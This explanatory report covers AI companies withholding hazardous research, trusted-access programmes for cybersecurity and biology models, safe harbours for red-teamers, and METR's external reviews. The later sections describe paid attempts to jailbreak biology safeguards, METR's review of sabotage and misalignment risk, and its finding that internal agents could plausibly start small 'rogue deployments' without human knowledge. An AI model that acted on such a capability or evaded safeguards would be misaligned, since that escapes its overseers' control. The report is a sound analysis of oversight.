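| What the outsider sees (invented figures) | Hazardous findings | Harmless findings | Chance that the finding is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
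| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The company withholds the finding | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| It withholds the finding and gives up a product | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| It withholds the finding but keeps the product | 90 | 440 | 17% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or 27%, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 4, or 69%. The bottom row is slightly below the initial 20% because a company known to make sacrifices for real hazards has declined to make one here.

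The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A sceptic who thought only 2% of findings were hazardous would reach about 16% after seeing the costly act, and could reasonably remain unconvinced. The calculation also estimates only whether a finding is dangerous, not why the company withheld it. A company might withhold a hazardous finding only to keep it from competitors, and the public would be just as safe.

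An outsider should therefore look for behaviour that would make little sense if the finding were harmless, such as a decision that costs the company money. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview and subsidised its partners' use of it, which is more persuasive than a warning alone. But the cost was probably smaller than it looks. The company could still use the model itself, the announcement brought it a lot of attention, and it put a model of the same class on sale two months later. A company that is short of computing power may not be able to serve many more customers anyway. The hidden limits on Fable are even weaker evidence of danger, since they cost Anthropic little and hindered its potential competitors.

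A specific reason is better evidence than a general one because someone could disprove it. For each thing it withholds, the company should name the misuse, the kind of person who could carry it out, and what the withheld part would add to what that person already has. OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4 doesn't do this. Anthropic's explanation for withholding software flaws does, because publishing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers exactly where to look.

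An end date for withholding research can also help distinguish a safety reason from a commercial one, if the date depends on the hazard. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once people have installed the repair, so that is a natural time to publish. DeepMind's six-month embargo isn't tied to any obvious hazard. Dangerous knowledge seldom becomes safe after exactly six months, but half a year is a useful lead over a competitor. Some hazards, such as a recipe for a pathogen, may never end, and then a company can only promise to reconsider by a certain date.

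An outsider's agreement can be as strong a piece of evidence as a costly act. Suppose a reviewer examines all 660 withheld findings in the example and judges 80% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the harmless ones to be hazardous. The reviewer would then agree with the company on 144 hazardous findings and 48 harmless ones, so a finding they agreed on would have a 75% chance of being hazardous. If the reviewer saw only what the company chose to show and agreed every time, the chance would stay at 27%. The public therefore has to know that the reviewer could have disagreed, and it helps if the reviewer sometimes has.

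Companies could learn to imitate all of these signs by making sacrifices that matter little to them or choosing friendly reviewers. The signs are most useful when considered together and across many decisions by the same company.

### When somebody else had a say

Other fields have faced the same problem, and in some of them the person who wanted secrecy did not have the last word.

In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish work on cryptography, which had been almost entirely a government subject. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that foreign countries would adopt codes it could not read. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applicants, including George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the orders after protests. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council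 on Education proposed a voluntary trial in which researchers would send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The authors and journals kept the final decision. Some researchers took part, the NSA asked for few changes, and public cryptography continued to grow. The agency was not a neutral judge of the danger, since weak public codes made its work easier.

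An AI company could easily adopt this arrangement, and Anthropic and OpenAI did something like it in 2026 when they told the US government about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography. But voluntary review modestly restrained academics who wanted to publish. When a company and a security agency would both prefer silence, neither argues for publication. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed. The paper came out only because a copy had already gone to outside reviewers and reached John Gilmore, an activist, who posted it online.

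In computer security, the person who finds a flaw usually decides when to publish it. Many finders give the software's maker a fixed period to repair it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the repair. Microsoft, which had asked it to wait, complained that this put customers at risk. Google's motives were also open to question because it competed with Microsoft, but it had announced the rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

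The deadlines seem to have made companies act faster. By Project Zero's own count, makers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under the deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

The deadline works because the company that wants more time does not set it, whereas an AI company that withholds its own research decides for itself how long to wait. It could give up some of that control by announcing a publication date for each withheld finding and having to justify any extension to an outsider. This would suit flaws that somebody can fix better than it would suit a dangerous model, because, as with GPT-2, there may be no fix to wait for. AI companies could still adopt one part of Project Zero's practice in almost any case. In a trial that began in 2025, Project Zero announces within a week of reporting a flaw which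 product is affected, without describing the flaw. Outsiders then know that the flaw exists, whose product has it, and when to expect the details.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is closer to the most serious AI cases, because no quick fix was available. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December, an expert board advising the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

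The board could only advise, but the US National Institutes of Health had funded the research, and the journals agreed to wait. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The American board read revised papers in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to favour that result. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

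People who had not done the research read the complete papers, disagreed about them and reached a decision within months. The public learned how they had voted. That meets the test of outside agreement much better than anything a frontier company has done on its own. But the board's influence came through the journals and the funder. Frontier companies pay for their own research and can publish it on their own websites, as Anthropic did with the Mythos Preview results, or decline to publish without losing a grant or a career. Export law would be easier to apply to them, because it covers private companies whether or not they need a journal. The Dutch government used it to require Fouchier to get a licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

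The Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Salesforce had consulted about its 2019 model, tried to write rules specifically for AI research. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should say more in their papers about possible harms and make it normal to discuss them. The leaders of research groups should review those harms early in a project and praise staff who identify them. Conferences and journals should consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for the riskiest papers.

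These recommendations left the decision with the companies. The partnership had no power over its members and did not propose a body that could order anyone to publish or withhold a paper. Some conferences were already moving in the same direction. NeurIPS, one of the largest, had started asking authors for a statement on wider impacts in 2020. But a conference can review only what people submit, which excludes papers that a company withholds for commercial reasons and models that it announces only on its website. The advice to research leaders would apply best to such work, since a company can follow it without a journal. Early review is also useful because a company has less to lose from a warning before it has spent heavily on a model.

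In 2026 the US government intervened directly in the release of AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security and the models' hacking abilities. These interventions gave the government, and not only the seller, a say in which models were too dangerous to sell. However, they concerned only release, and a government that worries about a model's hacking abilities may also want to use them.

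## Does trusted access answer the objection?

A company that considers a model too dangerous to publish can still let selected people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity and biology. Whether this answers the critics depends on who gets access, who decides, and what users may do with the model.

### Using a model without having it

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind such programmes. A trained model is a file of weights that people can copy, inspect and change, but people can also use the model without having the file. A developer can therefore keep the file on its own computers and let others send requests, allowing some uses and not others.

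Shevlane thought this worked better than publishing some parts of a model and withholding the rest. Microsoft researchers tried partial release in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often wrote offensive text. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to make it write. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole thing. When a technology has both good and bad uses, developers can rarely release just enough information to allow only the good ones. They also can't stop the first recipients from passing information on.

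A developer that keeps its model closed can set rules for each kind of user and use, monitor what people do, and revoke their access. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020. It sorted uses into generally safe ones, forbidden ones such as spam, and ones it would judge case by case. OpenAI would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it was keen to prevent open-ended chatbots. A researcher could even study a closed model's internal workings by sending the developer a program that analyses the model's activity. The developer would run the program and return the results.

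Shevlane expected critics to object that this centralises power, and gave two replies. One is that people who already have power often gain the most from a technology that is open to everyone. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but it is mainly the police who can use them, and an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. This reply is less convincing for a model that finds software flaws, since a volunteer who maintains a small program can use it as well as a bank can.

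The other reply is that open release lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. That is true, but customers of a closed model have no say either. Shevlane accepted that structured access would disperse the developer's power only if it became part of a wider system of government. Governments could set standards for who gets which capabilities and require developers to give researchers a minimum level of access. An independent organisation could also host models from many developers and decide who may use each one.

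Anthropic raised a similar possibility in April 2026 when it announced Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for such work. In October, Anthropic moved the project's members into a programme that it runs itself.

### From application to appeal

That programme is the Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security workers versions of Claude that refuse fewer of their requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and flight software.

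Suppose a small firm that tests companies' defences wants Red Team Access. An administrator applies through a website, giving the firm's legal name, address and registration number and showing a government photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, Persona, another company, holds these images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

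The firm must then prove that it does the work it describes. If it has no recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, it must have existed for at least a year, advertise its services, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent report or client reference. It must also attest to its security precautions, including background checks on staff and logins that resist phishing. Anthropic warns that meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. It aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed it down. It may grant Defense Access while the firm waits.

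Approval lets up to 75 people use the models on the firm's own systems. The firm tests other people's systems, so it needs a second approval before it can serve clients. Anthropic normally keeps members' data for 30 days to watch for misuse, and its staff may review requests that an automatic filter has flagged. Some customers are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic is introducing a system that would store the data on the customer's infrastructure.

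Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The published procedure does not include an appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

Checklists limit Anthropic's discretion most at the application stage, where an applicant either has a registration number or does not. The company has more discretion when it judges whether the work is suitable, and most when it decides whether to remove someone. OpenAI's August 2026 terms for its cybersecurity programme give it even more discretion. They let OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including suspending a customer without a refund, so a commercial reason would be enough.

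The danger of hacking doesn't require the company that suspends a member's account to also make the final decision. If a member appears to be attacking a hospital, the company can't wait for a hearing, but it could suspend the account at once and let an independent panel review the decision a week later. Banks and professional regulators already separate emergency action from the final decision.

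Vetting also provides only limited protection. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application form for its security programme, acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI uses them alongside its other safeguards. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September individual members have also needed a physical security key, and those without one return to ordinary access. A criminal may find it easier to steal a vetted person's account than to pass the checks, and the key makes that theft harder.

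### How the programmes differ

At first, organisations joined Glasswing more or less by invitation. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

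That is a sensible way to choose the first 200 defenders, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached one in a thousand of them.

The later programmes take applications from a wider public.

| Programme | Who can get in | Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
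| Project Glasswing | Organisations responsible for widely used software and infrastructure | Anthropic, after discussions with the US government | Up to $100 million in shared credits, then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens |
| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals in the lowest tier only | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | $8 and $40 for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
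| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists and their organisations | Anthropic, which built the programme with the US government | $8 and $40 for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Companies and governments; individuals in the lower tier only | OpenAI | Varies by model; payment does not guarantee access |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide; labs at US universities | OpenAI | Published prices for organisations; free seats for approved academic labs |

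Approval is now a bigger obstacle than price. At the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a student with $5,000 could buy 125 million tokens of output, ignoring input, compared with 40 million at Mythos Preview's price. Individuals on a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Eight months earlier, a student outside the chosen organisations could not have paid to use such a model.

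OpenAI's Daybreak, previously called Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defence, while Red allows advanced security assessments and is open only to organisations. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the programme, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, so a verified independent researcher gets the same refusals as anyone else. Even organisations in Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

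GPT-Rosalind is a family of OpenAI models for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI at first limited it to qualified business customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Applicants must show that their research is legitimate and has a clear public benefit. The application form in use in July 2026, OpenAI's *Request access*, also required them to have procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person responsible for safety.

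The programmes generally allow members to disclose flaws they find in other people's software. The Cyber Verification Program covers independent bug-hunting and coordinated disclosure, and OpenAI's August terms also permit responsible disclosure. Glasswing may have begun with tighter rules. Tech Jack Solutions, relaying a report by Computing UK, writes that a non-disclosure agreement first stopped partners from sharing flaws outside the group, and that Anthropic later let them share with maintainers and the public. If this second-hand account is right, the original rule prevented partners from warning smaller companies that used the same vulnerable software.

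### Picking winners among defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes these programmes as a new centre of power in the security industry. A security company's success used to depend on its talent, data and infrastructure, and now it also depends on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were among Glasswing's launch partners. A smaller competitor that was not on the list had to sell its services without the model.

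Anthropic also competes in this market. Its product Claude Security scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, and by September it ran on Mythos 5.1. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) did not yet let members apply to sell their own scanners built on the programme's models. Some companies had another way to sell products that used Anthropic's technology, because *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that Anthropic was working with its security partners to put the model into their products.

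By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for products whose customers can neither instruct the model nor see its raw output. That condition makes good sense for safety, because a product that passed on customers' instructions would let unvetted people use the model. But the same caution gave Anthropic and its partners a head start over other members.

### Who still can't get in

Universities can apply to the Cyber Verification Program as organisations, but the rules for Red Team Access suit them poorly. Those rules describe the evidence needed from company red teams, testing firms, small testing firms and government teams. A university group that studies how AI writes exploits is none of these. It might qualify for Defense Access, but that doesn't cover exploit development.

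In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate academic plan open only to labs at US universities. Universities elsewhere have to apply under a business or enterprise agreement. The academic plan excludes the API, which lets researchers build a model into their own software. A lab on this plan could use GPT-Rosalind to interpret its results but would find it harder to run the same test thousands of times and measure how often the model makes mistakes. However, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites academics to propose defensive projects that use the API.

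Nationality matters in the other programmes too, partly because the US government has a role in them. When the government lifted the export controls that had interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access to a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations when it was released in September. The company said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

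Under the October rules, Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are reasonable, and Shevlane had argued that structured access could keep AI away from governments that would use it for repression. But the rules leave an American company and the American government to decide which foreign institutions to trust.

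Some foreign authorities have access, including Britain's AI Security Institute. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access in June. An agency with access to a model can use it to defend its own networks and can learn what it can do. But if that access depends on Anthropic's permission and US export rules, the agency can lose it just when it most needs to examine a new model.

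OpenAI planned to extend its cybersecurity programme to American public bodies "at every level", including local agencies that run benefits and emergency services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. A town council in Ohio may therefore have easier access to these models than a national regulator in a country that neither company has prioritised.

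### Permission to test the model

A member of Daybreak may use a model to look for flaws in a browser, but that is different from looking for flaws in the model itself. To find out whether a safeguard works, a researcher has to try to defeat it, which looks exactly like misuse and can break the company's rules. The cybersecurity programmes relax some refusals but leave the rest of the usage policy in force. OpenAI also has a programme that gives researchers free credits. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who think their work got them banned that OpenAI supports responsible safety research but that they must still follow its policies.

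Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour as the remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers who follow rules for disclosing what they find. Researchers feared legal claims under American laws against hacking and bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. To keep criminals from abusing this protection, an independent organisation could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

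The fear had some basis. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had repeatedly lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could produce near-copies of film stills. Several companies already promised not to sue people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into a customer database. But these promises often did not clearly cover tests of a model's behaviour, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

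The promise not to ban researchers probably matters more than the promise not to sue them, because a company that dislikes someone's research can close their account without going to court. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI safety research, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own services and not from the copyright rule.

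Longpre and a larger group extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, so that companies could reproduce each problem and judge how serious it was. They asked companies to accept reports about a wide range of harms and to protect the people who submit them. They also wanted a shared centre to pass each report to every affected company, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. At present a researcher may have to find the right contact at each company and hope that none of them objects.

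Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid people to defeat particular safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get past its biology safeguards on ten test questions. Participants had to apply, and a non-disclosure agreement barred them from publishing their prompts and findings. Secrecy is understandable for a working attack, but the agreement could also keep the public from learning how easily somebody had succeeded.

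The choice of testers can distort the evidence even if the company never rejects a critic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which an industry funds the honest researchers whose methods happen to suit it. Access could work the same way. Suppose 50 groups want to test a safeguard, and ten of them use a method that would break it. If the company admits ten groups at random, it has an 8% chance of missing all ten that use the method. If it instead picks ten at random from 20 groups it has worked with before, and only two of those use the method, the chance of missing both is 24%, even though every tester is competent and free to report what they find.

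Companies can also withdraw access that they give voluntarily. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that most social media companies gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and many projects that depended on it had to stop. A safe harbour only protects people who already have access, so it would not have saved these projects or let anyone outside the chosen organisations test Mythos Preview.

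### When the author does not choose the readers

A biology paper offers a different model of trusted access. Companies that make DNA to order screen each request for sequences that could produce something dangerous, usually by comparing it with known toxins and viruses. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers.

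The researchers used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might still work. They didn't make any of the variants. When they ran the corresponding DNA through four screening programs, some missed many variants. The researchers privately told the programs' makers and worked with them on fixes. The improved programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

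Publishing the variants would have shown people how to get past screening, especially at companies that had not installed the repairs. Withholding them entirely would have stopped other scientists from checking the result or improving the software. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit. Anyone who wants them must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits what they may share.

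The material is divided into levels by hazard, so a reader who needs only the less sensitive part doesn't have to qualify for the rest. Microsoft paid for IBBIS to run the arrangement over the long term. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft therefore can't turn away a scientist because it expects an unfavourable result. A journal also had to accept the arrangement before the paper appeared, which gives outsiders more influence than they have over a company's blog post. However, IBBIS is not entirely independent. Alexanian worked there, it maintains one of the screening programs in the study, and Microsoft pays it for this work. The authors also first judged what was hazardous. A steward with no part in the research would be a better judge of complaints about it.

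IBBIS's arrangement would be harder to copy for a frontier model. Once IBBIS has sent an approved reader a file, it has little left to do. It can't be sure the reader will keep the file secret, a risk Shevlane warned about with any shared information. A frontier model needs expensive computers and constant monitoring, and giving its weights to another organisation would create a second place to steal them from. But the company could keep the model on its own computers and let an outside body decide who gets an account. The company could still suspend a user in an emergency, and the outside body would decide whether the suspension should last. No Anthropic or OpenAI programme works this way.

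### Which of the four claims it meets

Of the objection's claims, trusted access best answers the one about concentrated knowledge. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. An ordinary customer therefore loses little outside the restricted subjects, and a vetted customer can work on those too. The answer is incomplete because vetted customers still can't examine or alter the weights, and some security companies got the model months before their competitors. Trusted access also doesn't address the objection for a model that a company keeps entirely to itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

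The programmes help members check a company's claims about what a model can do. A member can run Mythos 5.2 on software with known flaws and count how many it finds. Far fewer members can test whether the safeguards work, since that requires permission to attack them, and using the model doesn't show them its training data or the company's internal incidents. People outside the programme must also trust a member that may not want to lose its access. An enforceable safe harbour would make members easier to trust, and so would a rule letting them publish any finding about the model after giving the company time to respond.

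The claim that companies decide what is dangerous still mostly holds under trusted access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which capabilities to restrict, write the entry rules and judge whether a member has broken them. Where the US government takes part, the company no longer decides alone, but foreign users and domestic critics gain no say. Published criteria do improve on the private choice of partners in April, because a rejected applicant can at least compare the decision with the rules.

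Trusted access mostly makes members accountable to the company, but the objection is that the company itself avoids scrutiny. Members show their passports, describe their work, let the company keep their data and accept penalties for misconduct. OpenAI's August terms made most customers liable without limit for certain claims that arise when someone uses their accounts to break the programme's rules. The company has no comparable duty to tell members how it uses the model itself.

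## What have outside reviewers been allowed to see and publish?

A company can also let outside reviewers read confidential evidence about its conduct and publish their conclusions, which gives the public a second opinion without revealing the hazardous details. The value of that opinion depends on what the reviewers may see and what changes the company may make to their text before publication.

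METR has reviewed frontier companies' safety claims since October 2025. It publishes many of the terms it works under, so outsiders can compare what it saw with what it was allowed to publish.

### Seven reviews in a year

The three rights in the table concern METR's own text. They are separate from any cuts a company makes in its own risk report. A dash means METR did not mention the right in its opening summary.

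| Review | What METR saw | Veto right | Redaction right | Right to disclose redactions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full risk report, an internal critique of it, test data, written answers, interviews | — | — | — | Risk low |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full risk report and other internal material | — | — | — | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
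| 8 May 2026: automated research, in Anthropic's February risk report | Internal material, some of it from earlier work with Anthropic | — | — | — | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| 19 May 2026: AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's best internal models, with their written-out reasoning, and unpublished information about their use | No, but companies could leave silently | Yes | Yes, where METR thought it important | Agents could plausibly start small rogue operations, but not highly robust ones |
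| 20 October 2026: misalignment, in Anthropic's August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Yes, not used | Yes, not used | METR disclosed that there were no redactions | Risk probably low, but the report far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026: automated research, in the August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | — | Yes | Yes | Risk low, but the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
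| 5 November 2026: the speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | — | Yes, used on most of the key evidence | Yes | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

The first review in the table, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), illustrates the procedure. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR read the full report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, interviewed key employees, and asked follow-up questions, including whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some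 of them. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut from its own report. METR found the cuts small and, on balance, justified. The cut material included how Anthropic trains its models and filters the training data, and METR agreed that publishing it would plausibly have helped competitors. METR accepted this commercial reason as well as a safety one because it thought the public lost little. It said the only cuts that affected its own assessment were about how far the newer models differed from earlier ones. However, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

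METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews of the company's risk arguments. The review of 8 May 2026 made it fairly clear that METR could have disagreed. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. The report also drew heavily on unpublished internal evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

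METR eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Similarly, in March, METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. In both cases, public use supplied evidence that Anthropic's report lacked. There would be no such evidence for a model that a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so a reviewer would depend much more on what the company handed over.

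The October 2026 review had the most restrictive terms that METR disclosed. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept their critical conclusions. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

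The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published in full, while the November 2026 assessment was published without most of its best evidence, even though its terms look more generous. This is probably because METR had seen more confidential material for the assessment. A reviewer who spends weeks with internal data has many more secrets to reveal than one who criticises the reasoning in a single report.

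METR had less control over its short pre-release evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary in September, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, which was longer than the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. But most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

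### Four companies and a silent exit

A review of one model before its release can miss what a company is doing with other models in private. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would start assessing each company as a whole and combine the results in public reports about the industry.

The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast each company was progressing. METR wrote each company a private report, asked which unpublished details the company would let it disclose, and then wrote the public report.

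METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

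The companies had no right to approve METR's public report. METR considered this a real improvement over some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but told them it was not asking for permission.

METR also acknowledged that any company could leave silently, for any reason, before it had approved the use of its unpublished information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Like a veto, a silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose METR carries out 20 assessments and 8 go badly for the company. If companies pulled out of half the bad ones and none of the good ones, readers would see 12 good results and 4 bad ones, and would conclude that 25% of assessments go badly when the true figure is 40%.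 If METR could announce each exit, readers would at least know that four results were missing.

The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged, subjectively, that the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not flag the companies' removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

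METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected the report. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, but a reader commented under the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, and METR's own account partly supports that view.

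### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its deepest review so far, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the loop Howard warned about in 2023. Outsiders had no good way to check Anthropic's June 2026 statement that its pace had not doubled.

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

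Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it saw from Anthropic, which includes figures on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists staffing data and employee surveys. Lorica says METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's figures for many things it could not measure itself.

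The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. Bot Mutiny reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

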